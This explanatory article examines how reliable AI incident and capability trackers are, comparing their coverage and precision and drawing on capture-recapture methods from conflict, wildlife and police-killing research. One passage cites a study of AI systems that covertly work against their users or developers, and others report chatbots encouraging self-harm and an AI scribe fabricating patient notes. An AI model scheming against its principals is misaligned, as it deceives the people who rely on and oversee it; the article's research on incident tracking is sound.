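# How reliable are volunteer and open-source efforts at tracking AI incidents and capability releases?

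## Who keeps the public record of AI incidents and model releases

An AI incident tracker is a public, continuously updated record of events in which an AI system reportedly caused or nearly caused harm. Other trackers record capability releases, in which someone publishes a new AI model or evidence of what a model can do. Non-profit groups, university researchers, companies and unpaid contributors keep most of these records, using news articles, court filings, company announcements and their own tests.

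Governments gather some of the same information, but TIME noted that laws in the European Union and California require developers to report only the most serious incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes databases built from news as the primary record of AI harm. Sean McGregor, a co-author, runs such a database and so has a stake in that judgement. Still, the paper found that as of May 2026 the vast majority of AI deployments fell outside any reporting framework.

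### Incidents, hazards and two kinds of error

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI scribe, a program that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes, had invented a claim that a patient took illegal drugs. The AI Incident Database lists the story as Incident 1695 on its page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. This is an AI incident in the usual sense because a particular event harmed a person and an AI system contributed to the harm. If a hospital had found the same flaw while testing the software, before it affected any patient's record, that would have been an AI hazard, which is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so.

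A tracker can miss an event like this or wrongly attribute it to AI. No tracker would list the error if the patient had never noticed the false claim or never told a journalist. And if the doctor had typed the claim herself but people blamed the software, the tracker would list an AI incident that never took place.

Coverage, the share of real events of a given kind that a tracker records, measures the first failure. Precision, the share of a tracker's entries that are what the tracker says they are, measures the second. Suppose AI scribes make 200 such errors in a year, and a tracker lists ten, of which eight are genuine and two are mistaken. Its coverage is 8 out of 200, or 4%, and its precision is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Improving one often worsens the other, since an editor who accepts every rumour will miss fewer events but make more mistakes.

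Precision is also much easier to study than coverage. Anyone can check a sample of entries against their sources, but measuring coverage requires the total number of real events, which nobody knows. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a specialised tracker of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, acknowledges that its compilers "will have missed some and gotten some wrong". To help readers allow for wrong entries, it grades the evidence that AI was used. Of the 289 attacks listed up to 17 November 2026, it grades the evidence as confirmed in 146, strong in 110 and merely suspected in 33, so a cautious reader can leave out the last group. For missing entries, it can only warn that the list excludes attacks nobody wrote up.

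### The main incident trackers

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. Early posts on its blog link it to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil-society groups. It now belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit set up to run it. The founders were thinking of the crash records that transport authorities have long kept so that engineers can avoid repeating accidents. Anyone may submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident.

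Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, state as the governing principle that AIID records publicly documented allegations and does not rule on every factual claim, which is why so many of its titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". They also distinguish a report, which is a source document, from an incident, which is the editors' short account of one event. The incident entry on OpenAI's decision not to alert Canadian police to a user's violent chats before a school shooting has 45 reports, according to the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page. The number of reports therefore reflects press attention as much as the number of events.

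AIAAIC is slightly older. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, it began in June 2019 as a private, professional project on the reputational risks of AI, and has since become an open public-interest resource independent of government and industry. It covers "incidents and controversies" involving algorithms and automation as well as AI, so an entry may concern a public dispute over a system that would not count as AI under a stricter definition.

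The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets common standards for its member countries. An OECD expert group started it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. It nonetheless has the least official-looking method of the records, and no government files anything with it. Software collects clusters of news articles from a commercial news service, and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, sort each cluster into incident, hazard or unrelated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the organisation does not independently verify the accuracy or completeness of the news articles.

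The MIT AI Incident Tracker is a derived tracker, which means it reworks entries from AIID instead of gathering its own as the original trackers (AIID, AIAAIC and AIM) do. An LLM pipeline, built and operated by the company Arcola AI, sorts each incident by cause and type of risk and rates the severity of the harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 kinds of harm, from physical injury to child sexual exploitation, with five levels for each.

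Trackers that are cited as independent sources may share the same data. The MIT tracker takes its incidents from AIID, so it lacks any event missing from AIID and repeats AIID's mistakes with severity scores added. Readers can easily overlook this common origin when they see the data in other publications. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) mentions that both TIME and the 2026 World Disasters Report had drawn on the tracker for incident trends. *AI Hacking Incidents* is also partly secondhand, since an incident database is the only source for 31 of its 289 attacks. AIID and AIM use different methods, but Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the two databases' news sources overlap substantially.

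### Definitions and sizes compared

Under AIID's definition, an incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated and which allegedly harmed, or came close to harming, people, property or the environment. Editors decide whether a system is implicated by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Qualifying harms are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Both definitions include harm from systems that work as designed, such as a voice-cloning program used by a fraudster. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also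 start from real-world harm and call their working definition "effects-based".

In practice, AIID and the OECD disagree about events that ended without harm. AIID's editors count a near harm as an incident if something outside the system prevented the damage. In their guide's example, a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the guide usually excludes the event, because the system's own safeguard worked. Under the OECD definition, an event without actual harm can only be a hazard. On 1 December 2026, AIM listed AI-driven cyberattacks on two Greek ministries as a hazard, because security staff had stopped them before any damage. AIID's editors could reasonably file the same attacks as an incident. Below, "AI incident" includes near harm.

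AIID's nearest equivalent to a hazard is an "issue", a potential harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. Its editors keep issues separate from the numbered incidents, while AIM's headline total includes both hazards and incidents. Comparing the two totals therefore requires subtracting the hazards from AIM's.

When Mengesha and colleagues made that comparison in spring 2026, AIID held 1,460 incidents, and AIM, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By 2 December 2026, AIM showed about 19,565 incidents and hazards together, up by roughly a third. AIID's incident numbers had reached at least 1783 in late November. Editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates, so the highest number is not an exact count, but the total must now be somewhere near 1,780.

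The two also grow at very different speeds. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new incident numbers for May, June and July, between one and two a day. AIM's total stood at about 18,935 on 10 November, so it gained some 630 entries in the following 22 days, or nearly 30 a day. (The OECD's methodology page gives an average of about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The recent growth fits the higher figure.)

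Part of the difference comes from what AIM includes, so it doesn't show that AIM's coverage is many times better. AIM's list for 2 December 2026 had three incidents and six hazards. Five of the hazards were warnings or advice from a public figure or an authority, including Elon Musk speaking about human extinction and the Greek prime minister telling students about deepfakes. The LLM-generated explanation for the Musk entry calls it "a speculative risk scenario" but still classifies it as a hazard. One day's list isn't a representative sample, but the OECD's definition allows such entries because it counts as a hazard any event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident. In these five cases, the LLM treated a public warning about possible harm as enough. The OECD's label for the site, an "automated media discourse monitor",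 fits these entries well. Mengesha and colleagues add that AIM can split one incident into several entries when coverage continues for weeks, while AIID's editors sometimes group related events under one title.

Size is therefore weak evidence of coverage. Daniel Atherton, AIID's lead editor, told TIME that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents and that not all of those stories reach the database.

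### Trackers of releases and capabilities

Other organisations record what AI developers publish and what their models can do. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps databases of notable models, the computing power used to train them, and the data centres behind them. LMArena, a company that began as a university research project, shows members of the public two anonymous answers to their question and ranks models by which answers they prefer. Artificial Analysis, also a company, runs models through standard tests and publishes their scores, prices and speeds. METR, a non-profit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, based on the time the task takes a skilled person.

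Coverage and precision also matter when tracking model releases. Developers normally want people to notice a new model, so a public release is harder to miss than a botched medical note. It is harder to establish what the model can do than to confirm that it exists.

### How far the word "volunteer" fits

People often speak of all this as volunteer work, and some of it is. The arrangements vary a great deal from one tracker to the next:

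| Tracker | Run by | Labour and support |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Non-profit | Public contributors, two incident editors, engineers from a research institute |
| AIAAIC | Independent public-interest project | Began as a private professional project |
| AIM | Intergovernmental body | Expert group, automated pipeline, foundation support |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | University research group | Researchers, a company's LLM pipeline, some grant money |
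| Epoch AI | Non-profit | Paid staff |
| LMArena | Company | Paid staff, unpaid votes from the public |
| Artificial Analysis | Company | Paid staff |
| METR | Non-profit | Paid staff |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on both volunteers and institutions. Its credited contributors include a former executive director who served as a volunteer, a contractor to the Partnership on AI, and university researchers who submitted incidents. Its engineers come from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, which became a partner in February 2024. In the January 2026 post *Funding the AIID*, the database's managers reported over 400,000 active users in 2025, said they needed lasting funds on top of project grants, and announced a one-year trial partnership with AI safety and compliance organisations.

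Here, an independent tracker is one run by neither a regulator nor the companies it covers. AIM qualifies because the OECD is not a regulator, although governments own the organisation. AIM also depends on the industry it tracks. According to the OECD's methodology, it uses OpenAI's models to sort the news, including news about OpenAI.

Citizen science and open-source intelligence (OSINT) have dealt with the same problems for longer. In citizen science, unpaid members of the public collect or classify data, for example by counting birds or sorting photographs of galaxies. Researchers can often compare the amateurs' answers with those of experts or a professional survey, so they have measured error rates, which the AI trackers mostly haven't done. OSINT, which is unrelated to open-source software, is the systematic collection and checking of publicly accessible material, such as videos from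 a war zone. Like an AIID editor reading a news story, its practitioners have to work out what happened without any power to question witnesses or demand documents.

Neither comparison is exact. An expert with a good photograph can usually settle which species a birdwatcher saw, but people often disagree about whether AI was involved in an incident at all, and the evidence may be on a company's servers.

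## How an event reaches an incident database, and which events do not

An AI system can do serious harm without anyone adding the event to an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters, all of which an event must pass to be included: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

### The six filters

Before the AI scribe's invention of a patient's drug use can enter a database, someone has to detect the harm. A patient who reads her own notes can do this, but it is much harder for a job applicant who gets a standard rejection from a screening program. Someone must then attribute the harm to an AI system rather than, say, a careless doctor. A record of the error, perhaps a saved copy of the notes, has to survive and reach someone who will report it, such as a journalist or a lawyer. A tracker then has to capture that report, and the event has to fall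 within the tracker's scope. AIID's editors usually exclude the robot that shuts itself down, for example, even if it meets every other condition.

Moderate losses at each filter produce a large loss overall, because the pass rates multiply. The table starts with 1,000 hypothetical events and assumes that 70% of the events that reach each filter pass it.

| Filter | What has to happen | Events left (invented figures) |
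|---|---|---|
| Start | An AI system causes harm | 1,000 |
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | 700 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI was involved | 490 |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | 343 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 240 |
| Capture | A tracker picks up the report | 168 |
| Scope | The event fits the tracker's definition | 118 |

The reporting probability, meaning the chance that an event is recorded once it has happened, is therefore about 12% in this example. A tracker's editors and volunteers control only capture and scope. Even if they captured every published report, the probability would rise to only 17%, because no one publishes anything about 760 of the 1,000 events.

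The rates also differ between kinds of event, which distorts the mix of entries as well as the total. Mengesha and colleagues give a high chance of inclusion to a fatal driverless-car collision that a regulator investigates. They give a very low chance to a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No single victim can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. Suppose, again with invented rates, that crashes pass each filter 95% of the time and credit cases 40% of the time. Out of 1,000 events of each kind, the database would hold about 735 crashes and four credit cases. A reader who took the entries at face value would think crashes were roughly 180 times as common.

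### How AIID and AIM find their reports

By spring 2026, AIID had received 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of them, an average of 40 each, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the rest. Most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about rather than searching for them. Some set up keyword alerts, or use LLMs and machine translation to find stories in other languages. Even so, the reading habits of a fairly small group affect what AIID contains.

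AIM's automated news feed does not depend on what anyone happens to read. It tends to split one incident into several entries because it uses a rolling four-day window. Articles that appear more than four days apart can become separate events, and lawsuits and analyses often keep an incident in the news for months or years.

Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM and AIID for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. AIM had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. AIID had 12 matching entries, six of them individual cases. The two searches used different tools, so the comparison is rough, but AIM's much larger intake did not yield more cases here. Both counts are tiny compared with the paper's estimate of 4 million such conversations that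 year.

Across all topics, AIM does add many incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) merged AIID, AIAAIC and AIM after screening out AIM reports that lacked actual harm or a contribution from AI. Of the resulting 9,001 incidents, 6,129 came from AIM and had no match in the other two databases. But AIM can find only what a news outlet has published, and AIID mostly has the same limit.

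### Which events the press picks up

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) studies AI systems that covertly work against what their users or developers want. It argues that news-based databases lean towards incidents that are novel or emotive, have a human story, or cause obvious harm such as a death. A technical failure that hurts nobody rarely makes a good news story, even if specialists consider it important. Reports can also take weeks or months to enter a database.

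The topics in AIID have changed along with the news. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student project on AIID's blog, used software to group the database's reports by their wording. Robots and self-driving cars formed the most prominent groups between 2015 and 2018. By 2019 the focus had moved from robot mishaps to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI rose sharply. Some of this must reflect new products, but the students could not separate that from changes in journalists' interests because they had no list of the events that journalists ignored. A drop in the number of reports AIID took in during 2022 had a different cause, which the students identified as a limitation in its data collection.

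Press interest may also fade as a type of failure becomes familiar. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses AIID in an index of AI incidents for insurance, describes how public attention to AI brings in more reports, while individual failures get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the resulting under-reporting is probably by far the stronger effect, but does not measure it. Aviation offers some indirect support. News attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer, according to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). If rarity makes plane crashes more newsworthy, chatbot errors should get less coverage as they become common.

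Slow harms are hard to record for a different reason, which is that they may never produce a distinct event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. These databases probably under-count emotional dependence, subtle persuasion and other gradual harms, according to the paper. It also found no first-hand accounts from children, as every account came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. The three databases rely mainly on English-language sources, so they probably also under-count incidents involving children in countries with little English-language coverage. Both under-counts are reasoned judgements rather than measurements.

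Many other failures stay inside companies. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies disclose incidents in their filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where listed companies must describe risks that matter to investors. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings by a company involved from both before and after the event, and the company reported the incident in only 33 cases (1.7%). These omissions don't necessarily break the rules, since a large company can reasonably judge that one incident does not matter to investors. But all 1,901 incidents were already public, and companies have even less reason to mention failures that nobody else knows about.

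The filings also do not make up for the shortage of news about diffuse harms. They mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) describes a similar gap in critical infrastructure, where organisations hesitate to report failures and have little incentive to.

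Reporting laws can produce fuller accounts, but the public may not see them. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a draft of the European Union's code of practice committed signatories to give authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root cause analysis. The authorities have no mandate to publish what they receive. Aviation has much older reporting rules, but it also has gaps. Only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report, and pilots in Greece told interviewers that fear of blame and concern for their careers discourage them from reporting lesser incidents, as *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* notes.

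### What conflict researchers measured in Afghanistan

To measure what the press leaves out, researchers need a list of events from another source. Conflict researchers got one when WikiLeaks released an internal military database on the war in Afghanistan. *The higher the better?* (Weidmann, 2013) compared it with the Armed Conflict Location and Event Dataset (ACLED), whose entries for Afghanistan came from media reports.

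Weidmann kept only deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition troops in 2008 and 2009. This removed most of the military entries, because troops record many non-lethal incidents that never reach the international news. It left 2,568 events in ACLED and 3,559 in the military records. He then checked whether the two sources showed violence in the same places at the same times, using three levels of detail:

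| Area and period | Correlation between the two sources |
|---|---|
| Province, one month | 0.68 |
| District, one week | 0.29 |
| Square about 20 km across, three days | 0.15 |

A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. At the province level, the sources agreed in 692 of 816 cases on whether there was any violence. Most of that agreement disappeared at the district level, even though the two lists were of similar length. Vague locations in news stories may explain part of the mismatch in the small squares, but Weidmann points out that stories typically name at least the district.

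*A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) compared military records of almost all insurgent attacks with international news reports to find out why some attacks made the news and others did not. Attacks in areas with mobile-phone coverage were more likely to be reported. This was a problem for research on whether phones cause violence, because much of it relied on media data. In the study's media data, phone coverage seemed to go with more violence, but the effect disappeared in the military data, as Weidmann (2015) explained in a summary for the journal's website. An analyst with only news reports would have concluded that phones made violence more common, when they had actually made it more visible.

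Weidmann also proposed a test for reporting bias in places without military records. The press should report a bomb that kills 20 people whether or not the area has phone coverage. So if the apparent effect of phones shrinks as attacks become deadlier, reporting bias is a likely cause. Data from Africa showed this pattern, which suggests reporting bias but doesn't prove it, since phones might actually encourage small attacks more than large ones.

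News-based data was also often inaccurate about the events it did cover. In an article for Good Authority, a politics website, Weidmann described matching 1,077 deadly events in news-based data to military records. The two locations were within 15 km of each other for only about half of the events, and the location errors grew with distance from densely populated areas. Casualty figures agreed in about half the cases, and the press showed no general tendency to exaggerate or understate them. Places with few witnesses therefore produce less accurate stories as well as fewer of them.

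Other wars show similar gaps. Shaver (2022), in *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest*, compared news-based datasets with administrative records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. Under-reporting depended on the intensity of the violence, the weapons, the target and the perpetrator, and it especially affected non-deadly violence. Media-based data also failed to reproduce findings from leading economics and political science journals. Tirado, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) tried three ways of collecting events beyond the major news media, and all three found additional material that often differed systematically from news reports. This suggests a tracker gains more from a new kind of source than from more articles by the usual outlets.

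### Where and when volunteers record wildlife

Wildlife databases don't depend on newsworthiness, but where and when volunteers choose to look affects what they record. *Temporal trends in opportunistic citizen science reports across multiple taxa* (Knape, Coulson and colleagues, 2021) analysed over 50 million records of birds, butterflies, beetles, plants and fungi on a Swedish public website from 2000 to 2018. It used a statistical model to separate long-term growth from the effects of season, weekday, holidays and weather.

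In Sweden, bird records at least doubled at weekends in some parts of the year. New Year's Day often had more reports than any other day, although the country has considerably fewer bird species in winter. Many birdwatchers count the species they see each calendar year, and they restart their counts on 1 January.

Location matters as much as timing. *Spatial distribution of citizen science casuistic observations for different taxonomic groups* tested which landscape features predict the number of observations in a Portuguese volunteer database. Path density was the most important, with a significant positive relationship for seven of the eight groups of species. Wetlands also had more records of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles. This is probably partly because many animals live near water, but the records alone cannot show how much.

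Lake, Briscoe Runquist and Moeller (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Two decades of Landsat images reveal spatial and temporal dynamics of invasion*, a study of leafy spurge, an invasive plant in Minnesota. They compared 3,345 records, mostly from volunteers, with places where a model predicted the plant from satellite images. Both sets lay close to roads. The researchers take this as a sign that roadside disturbance helps the plant spread, but they also warn that volunteers' records often favour roadsides. The satellite predictions cannot fully separate the two explanations, because the researchers trained the model on the volunteers' records. Still, outside urban areas, forecasts of where the plant could live worked better when based on the satellite predictions than on the volunteers' records.

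This bias comes from collecting without a sampling plan, which professionals often do too. *Revealing biases in insect observations* found that volunteers' insect records were concentrated near cities and roads, and academic records near cities and protected areas. The academic records were more tightly clustered and left some areas unexplored, while the volunteers missed only five squares on the researchers' map. *Documenting biodiversity with digital data* compared pressed plants in scientific collections with records from iNaturalist, a website for volunteer naturalists. In two of its three study areas, the scientific specimens came from closer to roads. An AI tracker with a fully paid staff would have the same weakness if the staff relied on the news.

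### How far the comparison with AI holds

In all these fields, an event is more likely to be recorded if observers can reach it easily and find it interesting. Weidmann's result on phones has a close parallel in AI, because a product's popularity can affect both how much harm it does and how likely someone is to report that harm. His result on levels of detail probably applies to AI too. AIID is good evidence that chatbots sometimes encourage self-harm, but poor evidence that one company's chatbot did so more often than another's in a particular month.

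The size of the gap Weidmann measured does not carry over to AI incidents. Troops in Afghanistan could recognise attacks and recorded them, so Weidmann could measure what was lost afterwards, mainly at disclosure and capture. AI incidents can also be lost at detection and attribution, before any record exists. Few AI harms have an equivalent of the military database, although the crash reports that companies must file for automated vehicles come close. *The underreported death toll of wars* notes that even in conflict research, most studies that quantify reporting bias cover a single country.

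Ecologists can also correct for some of the bias in their data, since they can map roads and count how many people were observing each day. There is no comparable record of which companies settle complaints confidentially. Companies also have reasons to keep incidents quiet, such as the risk of a lawsuit, and wildlife recording has no equivalent problem.

Weidmann's test for reporting bias would also be hard to apply, because it assumes that the press reports severe events anyway. That assumption is reasonable for a fatal driverless-car crash, but it fails when harm is severe only in total, such as when a credit-scoring model costs each of 50,000 people a modest sum.

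AI incidents are easier to track than attacks in one respect. An attack happens once, but a fault in widely used software can recur wherever people use it, so a tracker can miss nearly every instance and still learn that the fault exists. If each instance had a one in 1,000 chance of entering AIID, independent of the others, a fault that affected 5,000 people would have a better than 99% chance of appearing there at least once. But if none of the 5,000 people can tell that an AI system was involved, none of their cases will enter the database.

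## Estimating how many events are missing

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many AI incidents a tracker missed, even if they can't identify each one. The usual method, capture-recapture, compares two incomplete lists of the same kind of event. The fewer entries the lists share, relative to their length, the more events are probably missing from both.

### The two-list estimate

Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. With events, those on the first list are treated as marked.

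Suppose a news-based tracker lists 60 errors by AI scribes in one year, a patients' organisation lists 40 from complaints, and 12 errors are on both lists. (All these numbers are invented.) The tracker has 12 of the organisation's 40 errors, or 30%. If those 40 are typical, the tracker also has about 30% of all errors, so its 60 entries imply a total of 200. As a formula:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of events on both. Together the lists contain 88 different errors, so 112 are missing from both. Multiplying the errors found only on the first list (48) by those found only on the second (28) and dividing by those on both (12) gives the same figure.

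When the overlap is small, the simple formula tends to give too high a total, and it gives no answer if the lists share nothing. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a corrected form:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the example, this gives 191 instead of 200. The correction matters more for short lists. If lists of 20 and 15 errors share two entries, the simple formula gives 150 and Chapman's gives 111. One more shared entry would lower these to 100 and 83, so neither estimate is very reliable when the overlap is that small.

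### What happens when an assumption fails

Both formulas assume that the population is closed, meaning the two lists draw from the same set of events. They also assume that the analyst matches entries correctly, that being on one list does not change an event's chance of being on the other, and that every event has the same chance of being listed. The table changes the invented example to break each assumption in turn.

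| Situation | First list | Second list | On both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 | 200 |
| Second list also includes 20 errors from the following year | 60 | 60 | 12 | 300 | 220 |
| Analyst misses three real matches | 60 | 40 | 9 | 267 | 200 |
| Analyst matches four pairs of unrelated errors | 60 | 40 | 16 | 150 | 200 |
| First list has ten extra entries that are false | 70 | 40 | 12 | 233 | 200 |
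| Second list's compilers copy 18 more errors from the first | 60 | 58 | 30 | 116 | 200 |
| Half the errors are far easier to find than the rest | 55 | 55 | 25 | 121 | 200 |

Copying distorts the estimate the most. The two lists still contain the same 88 errors between them, but the estimate of how many are missing falls from 112 to 28. The estimate also falls if both compilers read the same newspapers, because they will pick up the same stories and the large overlap will make both lists look nearly complete.

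*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) describes a subtler way for lists to overlap too much. Police and municipal social workers may collect their records separately, yet both hear mainly from communities that trust the government. Two groups that work in different regions, or draw on rival political parties, will instead share too few entries, which makes the estimate too high. In Lum and Ball's experience with records of killings, most lists overlap too much.

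An analyst with only two lists cannot tell whether they are independent, because the lists give three counts (first list only, second list only, both) but there are four unknown quantities to estimate. With three or more lists, the analyst can estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other.

In the last row of the table, half of the 200 errors are dramatic and have a 50% chance of appearing on each list, while the other half are minor and have a 5% chance. Nearly all the overlap comes from dramatic errors, so the estimate mostly leaves out the minor ones. Analysts often deal with this by estimating each type separately, but here the expected overlap among minor errors is only 0.25, so in most years the lists would share no minor errors and a separate estimate for them could not be calculated.

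The method still works if just one of the two lists gives every event an equal chance of being included. If the patients' organisation checked a random fifth of all appointments, it would find about 40 errors, including about 11 of the tracker's 55. The estimate would then be 200 again, even though dramatic cases are more likely to appear in the tracker.

### Police killings in the United States

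The US government has long had incomplete counts of people killed by police. Banks, Couzens and Planty's *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, written for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, compared the Bureau's own programme on deaths during arrest with the homicide reports that police forces send to the FBI. Over eight years between 2003 and 2011, the programme recorded 3,620 killings and the FBI 3,385. The estimated total was 7,427. By that estimate, each list had a little under half of the killings, and 28% were on neither.

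For that estimate, the analysts assumed that police forces that never reported had no killings to report. When they assumed instead that these forces resembled the others, the total rose to 9,937.

Lum and Ball objected that the lists were not independent. In 26 states, the Bureau's programme had found its cases only through the media, and a killing prominent enough to make the news was probably also more likely to reach the FBI. To correct for this, they used measures of dependence between lists from Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had three or more lists of killings. Their corrected total was about 10,000 killings, nearly half of which were on neither list.

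Without the correction, Lum and Ball estimated that 1,966 killings were missing from both lists, with a 95% confidence interval of 1,831 to 2,131. With it, their estimate was about 4,700. This is far outside the interval because the interval allows for chance but not for lists that depend on each other. A weakness of the correction is that it assumes American police records overlap in much the same way as records from countries with armed conflicts.

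News reports did much better in a later comparison. In *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) compared official death certificates with the 2015 entries in The Counted, a database that journalists at *The Guardian* had compiled mainly from local news. They removed 60 deaths that did not fit the official definition, such as accidental collisions with police cars, which left 1,086. They then searched the national death records for each person by name and year of birth, and confirmed the match using the date and state of death.

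This found 991 of the 1,086 people. The researchers assumed that officials had classified the other 95 deaths correctly at the same rate as the matched ones, about 45%. The result was:

| Where the death was recorded | Deaths in 2015 |
|---|---|
| The Counted only | 599 |
| Official statistics only | 36 |
| Both | 487 |
| Neither (estimated) | 44 |

The estimated total was 1,166 police killings. The Counted included 93% of them and the official statistics included 45%. The government had death certificates for the people it missed, but in most cases nothing on the certificate led officials to code the death as a police killing. They had coded 471 of the 991 matched deaths as ordinary assaults.

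These two lists are not fully independent either, because journalists and coroners both rely on what the police tell them. Feldman and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the highest measure of dependence that Lum and Ball had reported. This multiplied the estimated number of missing deaths by about 2.5, but the estimated total rose only to 1,233, and The Counted still included 88% of those deaths. A correction of similar strength had added more than a third to the Bureau's total. It had a smaller effect here because The Counted already included nearly every death in the official statistics, so the initial estimate of missing deaths was small.

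*Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), a study in *The Lancet*, extended the comparison to a longer period. It used The Counted and two other news-based databases, Fatal Encounters and Mapping Police Violence, to correct the official statistics. It estimated that these statistics missed 55.5% of about 30,800 deaths between 1980 and 2018, with the share ranging from 16% in Maryland to 84% in Oklahoma. The study treated The Counted as complete instead of using capture-recapture, so it did not account for deaths that the press had missed. The open databases it used began only in 2005, so the figures for earlier decades depend on a model.

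The Bureau of Justice Statistics had started to use open sources before either study appeared. It added web searches to its programme in 2009, and by 2011 the programme recorded 69% of the estimated killings. In 2015 it began testing a new system in which software sorted news articles, staff read the likely ones, and police forces and coroners then confirmed or added deaths. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (2019) gives results for 424 deaths over three months, including suicides and accidents during arrests:

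| Manner of death | Total found | Found first through the media |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 268 | 99.6% |
| Suicide | 75 | 83% |
| Accident | 50 | 54% |
| Natural causes | 6 | 17% |

The remaining 25 deaths had an undetermined or unknown cause. The same news search was thus almost complete for one kind of death and poor for another. The 99.6% is a share only of the deaths that somebody found. The agencies' additions are not an independent second list, because the Bureau had already shown many agencies the deaths it had found in the news.

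Deaths found through the media were also more likely to meet the programme's definition than those added from official sources. Of the 388 deaths first found through the media, 376 qualified. Police forces and coroners added 131 more, but only 48 of those qualified, mainly because many of the others had happened in jails or prisons.

### Iraq Body Count and the military logs

Iraq Body Count is an independent project that has recorded violent civilian deaths in Iraq since the 2003 invasion, using press reports and other public sources. WikiLeaks later released the US military's incident logs, which made it possible to check the project's work. In *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013) sampled 2,500 fatal incidents from the logs and rated how likely each was to be in the project's database.

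Of the records assessed, 23.8% had likely matches in the database. The share was 94.1% for incidents with at least 20 deaths, but 17.4% for killings of one person. Because large incidents account for so many victims, the database had about 46% of the deaths in the sample. The variation in match rates would have made a single capture-recapture estimate for all incidents far too low, for the reason given in the last row of the table of assumptions.

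Iraq Body Count did its own comparison and got a very different result for small incidents. Ball and Price report in *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count* that it matched 74% of the deaths in single-victim incidents. Both comparisons found a match rate of about 95% for the largest incidents. If the lists were independent, a match rate of 17% would mean that the true number of single killings was almost six times the number in the database, while a rate of 74% would mean it was only about 1.35 times.

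Much of the disagreement concerns entries that combine several incidents. One Iraq Body Count entry records 35 unnamed bodies found across Baghdad on 1 November 2006. The military logs also record 35 bodies in Baghdad that day, in 27 separate records. Iraq Body Count treated them as the same 35 people. Ball and Price respond that they could be the same people, different people, or a mixture, and that nobody can tell without names. They suspect that Iraq Body Count matched too many records, but accept that Carpenter and colleagues may have matched too few, because that study used a shortened version of the logs. Iraq Body Count's team disagrees with Ball and Price's conclusions.

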